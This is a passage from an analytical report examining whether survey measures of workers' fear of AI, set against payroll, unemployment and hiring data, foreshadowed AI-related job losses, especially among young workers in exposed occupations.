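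The panel studies can't rule this out. Dickerson and Green found that people's answers still predicted job loss after controlling for temporary contracts, recent unemployment and workplace size, but they had no information about how well each employer was doing. The Australian survey records whether someone was dismissed or made redundant, or whether the business closed, but not whether a machine took over the work, so researchers can't use it to compare how well people foresee job losses caused by machines with how well they foresee other job losses.

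AI may make the usual signs of job loss misleading, because a company can have plenty of orders while it plans to cut staff. Workers there who judge their job security by how well the business is doing would feel safe.

The cases of the teamsters and truck drivers don't settle whether workers can foresee their own job loss, because the technology that threatened them was visible. A young man in 1915 could see motor trucks in the street and read about them in magazines, and he had to judge the future of a whole trade rather than one employer's plans. Workers today can similarly try AI themselves and may judge correctly that their occupation has a poor future, but that would not tell them whether their own employer will cut their jobs this year.

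However, employers often find it hard to automate in secret. The staff who do the work now usually have to explain the procedures to the people setting up the software, check its early output and correct its mistakes. They may well understand what the software can do sooner than the managers who bought it. In the European surveys described earlier, industrial firms' hiring plans predicted unemployment better than consumers' fears did, which fits the view that managers know first about coming job losses. But managers also know first about falling orders, so the surveys are weak evidence about automation in particular.

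Workers are also well placed to see that their company has stopped replacing people who leave. But their own jobs may be safe, in which case they are right to report a low probability of losing them. A survey question about people's own jobs would miss this kind of displacement even if every respondent answered accurately.

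## What surveys about AI and jobs record

The standard confidence questions do not mention AI, so pollsters have written new questions about it. The answers depend heavily on whose job the question is about. In 2026, about seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, while fewer than one in five employees thought new technology was likely to eliminate their own job.

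### The country, the industry and one's own job

The best repeated survey question about jobs nationally is whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that 71% of 3,488 adults answered "fewer" in June 2026, up from 64% in 2024, while only 5% expected more jobs. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer rose from 61% to 73%, the largest increase of any age group.

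A stronger claim with a shorter deadline gets almost as much support. Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people, 68% of whom agreed that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years. Halving the period and adding "widespread" should have lowered the figure considerably but hardly did, perhaps because people tend to agree with statements put to them, or because they were expressing a general view of AI rather than a dated forecast. In either case, the answers are weak evidence of when job losses might come.

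Questions about people's own jobs get much lower figures. In early 2026, 18% of American employees told Gallup, a polling company, that their job was very or somewhat likely to disappear within five years because of new technology, automation, robots or AI. The figure for 2025 was 15% (Fortune, 2026). Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* reports that only 3% to 4% have answered "very likely" in most of Gallup's surveys since 2023. The question covers other technology as well as AI, so these figures can include people, such as warehouse workers, who fear robots but have never thought about AI.

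The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports answers to questions only about AI, which the bank's economists added to the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations in December 2024 and again a year later. Workers rated the statement "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" from 1 to 5, and the economists counted a 4 or 5 as worried. The share of worried workers rose from 5% to just over 10%. In the second survey, 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry.

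Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers to estimate their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. Most workers gave low estimates, and a minority with high ones raised the average. Until March 2026, the economists put this question only to people who used AI at work, so there is no trend yet for the whole workforce.

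That 20% looks too high compared with answers to a question that doesn't mention AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Inflation Expectations Cool as Perceived Job-Loss Risk Rises* (2026) reports that in November 2026 people put their chance of losing their job for any reason within one year at 15.4%. If the chance stayed the same for a second year, the two-year figure would be about 28%, and AI would account for about 70% of it. Yet according to People Matters, only 1% of laid-off workers in Gallup's data blamed AI. Workers may expect the future to differ sharply from the past, but naming a single frightening cause probably also makes people give it more weight. An analyst therefore can't subtract the 20% from the 28% to find the risk from everything else.

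| Source | Date | What respondents judged | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | June 2026 | AI will mean fewer American jobs | 20 years | 71% |
| Verasight | May 2026 | AI will cause widespread job losses | 10 years | 68% |
| Boston Fed | December 2025 | AI will bring layoffs or fewer workers in their industry | Not stated | 60% |
| Gallup | Early 2026 | New technology, including AI, is likely to eliminate their job | 5 years | 18% |
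| Boston Fed | December 2025 | Worried about losing their job to AI | Not stated | 10% |
| Hartley and colleagues | March 2026 | Chance of losing their job to generative AI | 2 years | 20% on average |
| EconoTimes | November 2026 | Chance of losing their job for any reason | 1 year | 15.4% on average |

### Why the country looks worse off

Differences in wording, period and sample explain only part of the gap between these answers. The Philadelphia Fed put two nearly identical statements to the same 2,632 workers between December 2025 and January 2026. About 63% agreed that AI was affecting the job market overall, and 27% agreed that it was affecting their own job and career opportunities.

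Both answers can be right, because if employers in an industry cut 5% of their jobs, everyone who works there can correctly expect layoffs while 95% correctly expect to keep their own job. Lost hiring widens the gap between the two answers, because people who already have jobs keep them. Many people seem to be thinking of lost hiring. In a May survey by SurveyMonkey (2026) for the broadcaster CNBC, 53% of workers said AI was taking away entry-level opportunities, but only 29% said so of senior jobs.

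People also learn about the two subjects in different ways. They see what AI does in their own workplace, but most of what they know about the national job market comes from the news or from other people. The Philadelphia Fed's results by industry fit this. Its score for each statement is the percentage who agree minus the percentage who disagree:

| Industry | AI affects my job and career | AI affects the job market |
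|---|---|---|
| Information, professional and business services | +7.0 | +58.5 |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | −8.5 | +55.0 |
| Retail and sales | −30.2 | +40.8 |
| Construction | −41.3 | +39.5 |

Construction workers mostly see no effect of AI on their own work but believe it is affecting the job market. Scores for respondents' own jobs differ by up to 48 points between industries, while scores for the job market differ by only 27. Answers about respondents' own jobs are therefore a better guide to where AI is having an effect.

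In the panel studies, workers overestimated their chance of losing their job by a factor of two to five. Complacency could therefore be a third reason for the gap only if workers were complacent about AI in particular.

Asking people about friends and acquaintances, rather than about the country or themselves, can produce a high figure even when AI has displaced few workers. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports a poll in which about 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. If one worker in 200 has lost a job to AI, and each respondent is thinking of 60 people, the chance that at least one of the 60 has lost a job to AI is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or 26%. Respondents may also be wrong about why a friend was dismissed.

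### Graduates' fears

The general surveys may show an effect of AI even though they don't ask about it. Fox noticed that in responses to Michigan's five-year question, graduates had overtaken less-educated workers by late 2025 as the group most afraid of losing their jobs. The New York Fed's survey showed a similar pattern.

Graduates' worries about technology started to grow before hiring became so weak. The Star's *Fear of being made obsolete grips college-educated US workers* (2023) describes a Gallup survey in which the share of workers afraid that technology would make their jobs obsolete rose from 15% to 22% in two years. Nearly all of the increase was among college-educated workers, and the share of them who were afraid more than doubled. The survey took place less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when US unemployment was below 4%. A general shortage of jobs is therefore an unlikely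 explanation, although technology companies had been cutting staff.

There are also good reasons to doubt that AI explains the reversal:

- **Young people without degrees are struggling too.** The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen over the last three years both for young graduates and for young people without a college education, who are much less likely to do AI-exposed work. It concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness.
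- **Better-off people have been the gloomier group before.** In late 2008, 74% of the top third of earners in the Michigan survey expected unemployment to rise, against 59% of a lower-income group, as Quartz (2026) reports. That question was about the country, so the parallel is loose, but AI had nothing to do with it.
- **Graduates are not the most pessimistic about technology.** Pulsenomics' *Is AI Weakening America's Animal Spirits?* describes a survey of 1,602 people in November 2025. For the first time since it began tracking the question, more people thought new technologies tended to destroy jobs than to create them. The better-educated still thought the opposite. The question was about technology in general, though, and someone can believe that steam engines created jobs and that AI will not.

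AI may be one cause of weak hiring, so the two explanations are not entirely separate. The New York Fed's 2025 survey of businesses in its region found that companies hiring less because of AI had mostly cut back on jobs requiring a college degree. The bank thought this might explain "some small part" of graduates' difficulties, according to Fortune (2025). Graduates' fear is therefore better evidence of trouble in office work than of what is causing it.

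More recent figures are mixed. In SurveyMonkey's poll of May 2026, 25% of graduates said AI had made their job feel less secure, compared with 16% of people without a degree. The New York Fed's *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026) reports that the average job-loss probability fell to 13.8% in August, and that people with no more than a high-school education and those earning under $100,000 drove the improvement. That would have left graduates relatively more worried. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Expectations Hold at 3.9% as Job Concerns Grow* (2026) reports that the increase in expected national unemployment in October came from people without a degree.

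Graduates fear losing their jobs but are also optimistic about pay. In February 2026 the University of Michigan found that they expected much stronger income growth than other people did. They may think AI will probably raise their pay but could end their careers, and averaging the two answers would hide this.

### The record low for finding work

The other possible trace of AI is in the New York Fed's question about finding a new job, where the average answer fell 4.2 points from the month before to a record low in December 2025. The bank's *Labor Market Expectations Deteriorate as Job Finding Expectations Reach Series Low* (2026) attributes the drop to people in households with incomes below $100,000. It was steepest among people over 60 and those with no more than a high-school education. If fear of AI had been the cause, the drop should have been steepest among graduates and office workers.

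| Survey month | Chance of finding a new job | Chance of losing one's job | Chance of higher national unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 47.3% | 13.8% | 42.1% |
| December 2025 | 43.1% | 15.2% | 41.8% |
| April 2026 | 46.0% | 14.6% | 43.6% |
| May 2026 | 43.7% | 15.1% | 43.2% |
| August 2026 | 45.4% | 13.8% | 44.4% |
| October 2026 | 46.5% | 13.9% | 45.3% |
| November 2026 | 46.6% | 15.4% | 41.8% |

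(The figures for November 2025 and April 2026 come from the changes reported a month later.)

The New York Fed's *Household Financial Outlook Deteriorates; Short-Term Inflation Expectations Decline* (2026) reports that the average dropped again in May 2026. By November, however, it had recovered most of its December 2025 loss. Meanwhile, according to *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, the share of service companies in the region using AI rose from 40% in 2025 to more than 60% in 2026. If AI had been the main reason for people's pessimism about finding work, that pessimism should have deepened as more companies adopted it.

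Weak hiring explains the record low better. Fox noted in January 2026 that layoffs were rare, but the official hiring rate was lower than at any time in its 25-year history outside the Great Recession and its aftermath. People were describing the labour market accurately, which makes the question a good gauge of current hiring, but the low was not an advance warning.

In November 2026, respondents' average estimate of the chance of higher national unemployment fell by 3.5 points, while their average estimate of the chance of losing their own jobs rose by 1.5 points, to its highest since March 2025. The midterm elections could explain the fall but probably not the rise, which came in a month when employers cut jobs. Still, a similar rise in December 2025 had disappeared by February, so the latest one may not last.

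### Fear and AI exposure

If workers' fear reflects what AI can do, it should be greater in occupations where AI can do more of the work. Hartley and colleagues compared the answers to their survey with an exposure score based on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could greatly speed up. Workers in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 21%, compared with 16% among workers in less exposed ones.

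Workers exposed to AI see a 21% chance of losing their job to it, compared with 16% among people whose work AI can barely do. The difference is in the expected direction, but because even the second group answered 16%, much of the 21% is probably also general anxiety or a habit of giving high percentages. A national average of such answers would mostly measure this shared component. The five-point difference between the groups is a better signal, though much smaller.

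Among people who used AI at work, each extra ten hours of use a week was also associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of losing one's job to it, even within the same broad occupation. The most fearful users were more likely than others to use AI for programming (17% against 13%) and less likely to use it for writing (34% against 49%). Hartley and colleagues suggest that people become more afraid when they watch AI do the core of their job than when it helps them draft. But the fear could come first, if people who already worry about their jobs use AI more to keep up.

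Makridis found the same connection in Gallup's data. People who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear losing their job within five years. Fear was also higher in occupations more exposed to AI, and that gap began to widen in early 2026. A warning system would be designed to detect this kind of change, although Hartley and colleagues found no clear rise in layoffs in exposed occupations up to late 2025.

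Other results fit less well. In the Boston Fed's survey, worry about losing a job to AI was most common among workers in consumer services (23%) and leisure services (21%), ahead of firm services (15%). The panel is small, with few people in each industry, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The Boston Fed's economists also found that 21% of workers who were neutral about whether AI had made them more productive were worried about their jobs, compared with about 6% of those who strongly agreed that it had and about 6% of those who strongly disagreed. The economists suggest that the neutral group had handed some tasks to AI without gaining much from it. If so, fear would peak partway through AI adoption and then fade for workers who learned to use it well, whether or not their employers still needed as many of them.

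Employers affect the answers too. Frequent AI users were generally more afraid than occasional users, but the gap was 11 points smaller among those who felt their employer cared about their wellbeing. Caring employers may protect jobs, but if they are only more reassuring, two workers facing the same risk will give different answers.

Workers who worry more about AI may even be less likely to lose their jobs. Gallup found that regular AI users were less likely than others to have been laid off, according to Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*. This is a reason not to treat frequent users' fear as a measure of current danger, though it doesn't prove they are wrong to worry about AI, because those layoffs had many causes.

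### How far information alone moves the answers

A randomised experiment can show how much of the fear comes from news. Comparing occupations can't, because people in exposed jobs both use AI and read more about it. In the experiment, researchers give information about automation to randomly chosen respondents, then ask everyone the same questions. Nobody's job changes during the interview, so a clear difference between the groups' answers must come from the information.

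The political scientist Baobao Zhang reported three experiments with American workers in 2019. Telling workers about the present and future effects of automation convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

Philipp Lergetporer, Katharina Wedel and Katharina Werner reported in 2023 on an experiment in Germany that dealt more directly with people's own jobs. They told randomly chosen workers how easily machines could do the work of their occupation. Workers had, on average, underestimated this. Those who were told became more concerned about their professional future and expected more change at work. Unlike the Americans to whom Golin and Rauh gave a similar message, they also became more willing to take training, especially those in occupations that were easy to automate.

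So information can raise fear about the country and about one's own career without any change in employment. This weakens the idea that answers about the respondent's own job are unaffected by news, though they seem fairly unaffected by politics. The German workers' answers may have become more accurate, because they were responding to an estimate of their own occupation's risk. But a survey that records such a change reflects the estimate, which a government could have consulted directly.

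These effects may be larger or smaller in 2026. An experiment measures the response to one piece of information, whereas most people have now seen years of coverage of AI. One more article would probably affect them less than it affected Zhang's respondents, though a sudden wave of layoff reports could affect them more.

### The AI Anxiety Index

At least one existing index combines fear of AI with other data and calls itself an early-warning tool. In The Digital Economist's *The First-Rung Problem*, a policy organisation proposes an AI Anxiety Index and tests it on ten countries. The formula is:

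score = 0.30 × exposure + 0.40 × fear + 0.30 × (100 − trust)

Data on exposure come from the International Labour Organization's estimates of how much work generative AI could affect. Data on fear come from Ipsos polls on whether AI will reduce job opportunities, and data on trust come from the Edelman Trust Barometer, a survey of confidence in government and other institutions.

Imagine a country with an exposure of 40, fear of 50 and trust of 50. Its score is 12 + 20 + 15, or 47. The table shows what two invented changes would do:

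| Situation | Exposure | Fear | Trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 50 | 50 | 47.0 |
| Alarming news about AI and a corruption scandal, with no jobs lost | 40 | 65 | 35 | 57.5 |
| Employers stop hiring juniors, but a popular new government takes office | 40 | 50 | 65 | 42.5 |

In the second row, the score rises by 10.5 points although employment is unchanged. That compares with a gap of about 15 points between the pilot's average for the United States, Britain and France (52.1) and its average for Japan, Singapore, India and China (36.8). In the third row, AI is displacing workers and the score falls. Exposure doesn't change in either case, because it estimates what AI could do, not what employers have done with it.

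The Digital Economist says its index is meant to show where disruption from AI is most likely to lead to social anxiety, distrust and political backlash, and is not a job-loss forecast. It therefore makes sense for the index to include trust in institutions, which would be irrelevant to a count of displaced workers.

Some evidence links fear of AI to political discontent. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry tended to be more pessimistic about politics, especially if they valued their work for more than the pay. But people who are gloomy in general might give both answers. The index's weights are also based on its designers' judgement about what drives backlash rather than on past cases. And one year of scores for ten countries can't show whether high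 scores come before political trouble.

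## Whether fear came before measured job losses in AI-exposed work

If fear of AI gives early warning, it should have risen before employment fell in the occupations that AI affects. To check this, we need to know when employment fell, and payroll records provide the best dates. The records show only small differences between occupations for most workers, but large ones for people in their early twenties.

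### The payroll records

ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, shares anonymised records with economists at Stanford. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The economists ranked occupations by how much language models could speed up their tasks, then divided them into five equal groups.

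Across all ages, exposure to AI made little difference to employment growth. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed fifths is therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. A year earlier this shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

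Most of the shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young people leave jobs in exposed occupations has fallen at least as much as it has in the least exposed occupations. Base pay has hardly diverged between the two groups.

More recent figures suggest that the gap is still growing, but more slowly. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, last updated in October 2026, young women's employment has grown 5.8 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. Over the past year the difference was only 1.8 points, because their employment also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, which includes a lot of cleaning and care work. For young men, the difference shrank from 5.2 points to 4.2. The least exposed fifth is a small group, so its figures are less reliable, but something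 other than AI seems to be holding back young people's employment too.

### Whether AI is the cause

The best evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether users hand whole tasks to Claude or work through them with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over tasks, but not in those where they mostly collaborate. The overall decline also persists when the economists exclude technology companies, or account for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates and suitability for remote work.

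However, young people's employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to the least exposed occupations before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This relative employment had boomed early in the pandemic, and about 13 points of its 30-point decline since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. The reversal was complete by the time ChatGPT was released, and the remaining 17 points came afterwards.

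Education may also account for some of the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. If the pandemic damaged students' education and employers hired fewer graduates as a result, the lower figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

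National data show a much smaller gap. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young people's employment between 2022 and 2024 grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth, a difference that could be due to chance. In the ADP records, it grew 13.2 points less. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, but in education, health and public administration, the government survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than unexposed ones. Some young people that banks and software companies didn't hire may have found office jobs in schools and hospitals. Changes in how the government weights its survey could also explain part of the discrepancy.

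Researchers using other data also disagree, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI relative to firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether employers encouraged staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work.

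Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the findings, says that estimates that control for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the choice of method. AI is probably one reason large employers have hired fewer young people for exposed work, but 19% probably overstates its effect nationwide.

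### Looking for the effect in national data

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, and Brookings, a think tank, examined whether AI had changed the mix of occupations across the American workforce. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most threatened occupations should have fallen. In October 2025 they reported that the labour market had been broadly stable in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Yale's analysis of October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment.

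This doesn't contradict the Stanford finding. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, which implies that exposed young workers were about 4% of the workforce. A 19% shortfall among them is 0.8% of all jobs, which is hard to see in the constantly changing national mix of jobs.

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published a measure of jobs' exposure to AI based on how people use it. A task counts if a language model could at least double the speed of the task and people use Claude for it at work. Full automation counts twice as much as assistance. On this measure, AI already covers 75% of computer programmers' tasks, while 30% of workers have no exposure.

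The economists used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the unexposed 30%. The gap had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that their method would detect a rise of about one percentage point.

They did find tentative signs of slower hiring. Each month, about 2% of people aged 22 to 25 start a new job in an unexposed occupation, and that rate has been stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point in 2024. Since ChatGPT's release, it has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, a barely statistically significant drop.

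Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) described Anthropic's detector as an early-warning system. The detector could help economists recognise AI displacement sooner, but it would not warn workers in advance, because the unemployment rate rises only after people have lost jobs or failed to find work.

Newer research does find an effect on unemployment. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) reports that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations take longer to find new jobs but are not leaving jobs any faster. Kaymak had later data than Anthropic's economists and measured exposure by what AI can do rather than how people use it. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

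Unemployment figures by occupation are of little use for studying new graduates, who have no previous occupation to report. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) classifies them by degree subject instead and finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects. Their earnings, which unemployment figures do not measure, fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

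Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with other groups. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this wider rate had not risen significantly either. Their main comparisons combine graduates in all subjects, so they could easily miss a rise in unemployment confined to a few subjects.

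### Call centres

Customer service is an obvious place to look for AI displacement, because chatbots can answer many of the questions these workers handle. In the ADP records, employment has fallen noticeably among customer service workers aged 30 or under and grown among older ones. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) puts worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries.

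Call-centre employment in the Philippines, by contrast, nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Most of that growth could have come before chatbots improved, so it doesn't refute Revelio's figures.

AI may also be helping to move this work abroad. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks AI makes it easier to trade labour across borders by removing language barriers. If AI translation lets an American company move its helpline to Manila, the American staff lose their jobs because of AI, but people still do the work. Those losses are not AI displacement as defined here, although they would look the same as displacement in American payroll records.

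### Fear and hiring on one timeline

Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that employment of young people in exposed occupations has been lower than a year earlier in every month since October 2023. The table lists that date and others from the employment data beside the surveys described earlier.

| Date | What changed | How certain the date is |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | The share of graduates afraid that technology would make their jobs obsolete more than doubled (Gallup) | Two surveys, two years apart |
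| Early 2023 | Young people's employment in exposed occupations began to fall behind (ADP records) | Visible in the records, but other causes probably contributed |
| October 2023 | That employment was lower than a year earlier for the first time in the current run (Richardson) | Exact month, but not a representative sample of firms |
| December 2023 | Call-centre employment peaked worldwide (Revelio Labs) | Exact month, but the cause is disputed |
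| 2024 | Young people started fewer jobs in exposed occupations (Anthropic) | Barely significant |
| 2024 to June 2026 | The share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce American jobs rose from 61% to 73% (McClain and Park) | Two surveys, and already high in the first |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | The share of workers worried about losing their job to AI doubled, from 5% to 10% (Boston Fed) | Two surveys of a small panel |
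| By late 2025 | Graduates became the group most afraid of losing their jobs (Michigan survey) | Gradual, and the question doesn't mention AI |
| December 2025 | The expected chance of finding a new job fell to a record low (New York Fed) | Exact month, but graduates did not drive the fall |
| Early 2026 | Fear of job loss began to rise faster in exposed occupations (Gallup) | Recent, and may not last |

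Most of these fears grew after hiring had weakened. In December 2024, more than a year after young people's employment in exposed occupations had started to fall, only one worker in 20 was worried about losing their job to AI. Survey answers about finding work reached their lowest point a year after that.

Only the fear Gallup found among graduates might have come before the job losses, and whether it did depends on when AI began to affect hiring. The gap in the ADP records began to open in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), another paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports that, after allowing for changes in each firm's overall employment, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They think other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier falls.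 Graduates' fear came first if AI's effect began in 2024, but Gallup's two surveys can't settle the order if it began in early 2023.

Even if the fear did come first, it would have been a misleading warning. Gallup asked people with jobs whether those jobs might become obsolete. Experienced workers in exposed occupations mostly kept theirs, and in the ADP records employment of those aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% up to June 2026. Young people looking for a first job lost out instead. The graduates in Gallup's survey may have correctly identified the kind of work AI would affect, but so far not the people it would hurt. Gallup's question set no deadline, so their fears could still come true.

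Fear of AI appears to have come first if the decline is dated from when the public learned of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published their findings in August 2025, almost two years after the fall in October 2023. By then, according to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI*, a Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that more than 70% of Americans worried about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. The public was worried before economists had much evidence, but the poll did not show which occupations and age groups were in danger, which a forecaster would have needed to know.

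Publication of the Stanford study also makes later surveys harder to interpret. The Boston Fed's figure doubled during the year in which the study received wide coverage. Some workers may have become worried because they noticed changes in their own workplace, and others because they read about the study.

No published survey tracks the fears of the people most affected, young workers in AI-exposed occupations. The New York Fed publishes average answers for people under 40, but these combine 23-year-olds who have just started work with 38-year-old managers. If young workers in exposed occupations became pessimistic in 2023 about finding work, the averages could easily fail to show it.

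### Why confidence surveys can miss lost hiring

A person who never gets a job can't report a fear of losing it. The Dallas Fed, another of the US central bank's regional banks, found that employment of young people in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into work from outside the labour force. Many of these people would have been leaving school or university. Layoffs and slower job finding among the unemployed played little part. Kaymak, however, found that unemployed people were taking longer to find work, but agrees that workers were not losing jobs faster.

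Workers in these occupations may even have given more reassuring answers as hiring fell. Suppose a company with ten junior analysts stops replacing the two who leave each year. The remaining analysts can all truthfully say that their jobs are safe, while the company's junior workforce shrinks by a fifth in the first year. The lower leaving rates in the ADP records are consistent with this, but they don't prove that jobs are safer, because they include resignations, and fewer people resign when other jobs are scarce.

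The surveys also probably include few of the people affected. Even if all 1,200 or so members of the New York Fed's panel had jobs and the panel had the same make-up as the ADP sample, only about 50 would be young people in exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall would mean that about ten people who might have held such jobs did not.

A general question about whether jobs are plentiful is more likely to pick this up, because parents can draw on their children's experience when they answer. A father whose daughter has applied for 200 jobs might well say that jobs are hard to get. But his answer would count no more than that of someone whose industry is hiring freely, and it would not show what kind of job she wanted.

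Even the question about finding a new job can miss the decline in hiring if only employed people answer it. Workers in their forties may correctly expect to find another job quickly, since employers are still hiring people like them. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking* (2026) reports that for most groups, the share of unemployed people who have been looking for work for at least six months is higher than before the pandemic. Graduates are still less likely than others to be out of work that long, but their advantage is shrinking.

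### Faster signals from employers and public offices

Confidence surveys compete with several other sources that come out quickly.

| Signal | Typical timing | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | Within days | Employers may not fill the post |
| Employers' hiring plans | Up to several months ahead | Plans change, and managers may hide their reasons |
| Announced job cuts | Often before the layoffs | Posts left empty, contractors |
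| New unemployment claims | Within a week | First-time job seekers, most freelancers |
| ADP payroll records | About a month | New firms, most small firms |
| American Community Survey | 9 to 20 months | Anything recent |

Job adverts gave the earliest sign. Eisfeldt and colleagues found fewer adverts for exposed occupations in data that ended in August 2023, two months before young people's employment in those occupations began a run of annual falls. Later employment data would have supported that warning for young workers but not for workers overall. Revelio Labs (2026) notes that job openings have fallen over the last couple of years while overall employment has held steady. AI may also be making adverts less informative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling.

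In principle, hiring plans give earlier warning than records of past events, and they can include jobs that employers intend to leave unfilled. In Europe, as described earlier, they predicted unemployment better than consumers' fears did. The New York Fed has also asked businesses directly whether AI was reducing their hiring. But it surveys a few hundred firms in one region, and managers who don't want to alarm staff have a reason to answer vaguely.

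The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts by the reason given, when there is one, but employers choose which reason to give. AllMind AI's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors* reports that employers blamed AI for 17,375 cuts in the first nine months of 2025 and economic conditions for 208,227. MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) reports more than 150,000 cuts in October alone, about 50,000 of them attributed to AI. The 50,000 may be a total for the year so far, in which case employers attributed about 33,000 cuts to AI in October. Either way, they blamed AI for more cuts that month than in the previous nine months combined.

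A company that has hired too many people may prefer to blame AI for layoffs because that sounds more modern than admitting a mistake. Other companies' cuts are missing from layoff counts. HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* describes how Commonwealth Bank of Australia scaled back a contract with an offshore supplier after introducing AI. Hundreds of jobs were lost, but the bank did not have to record any layoffs of its own.

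The October announcements also came just before the gloomy surveys of November and December 2025, so respondents may partly have been reacting to news of the cuts.

Unemployment claims data arrive quickly, count real events, and can show who is losing work. A study of Californian claims by Hyman and colleagues, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed occupations. This differs from the ADP records, which show no rise in departures, and may be an early sign that AI displacement is spreading from reduced hiring to layoffs. But claims exclude people who don't qualify for benefits, including graduates who have never worked. *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* (Monroe, 2026) discusses how AI could affect people outside the system.

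Fast labour-market indicators can mislead even when several are read together. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, published in late September 2026, the economist Guy Berger (2026) reviewed unemployment claims, job adverts, weekly payroll data and companies' headcount plans. He concluded that the labour market was regaining momentum and that the next jobs report was likely to be good. But revised figures show that hiring almost stopped in September, as households' low confidence had suggested, before recovering in October.

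### How long it took to recognise the effect of Chinese imports

The history of American manufacturing shows that better data don't guarantee quick recognition. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. American factories employed about 17 million people in 2000 and fewer than 12 million in 2010. The government published the falling totals every month, and customs records showed which Chinese goods were arriving.

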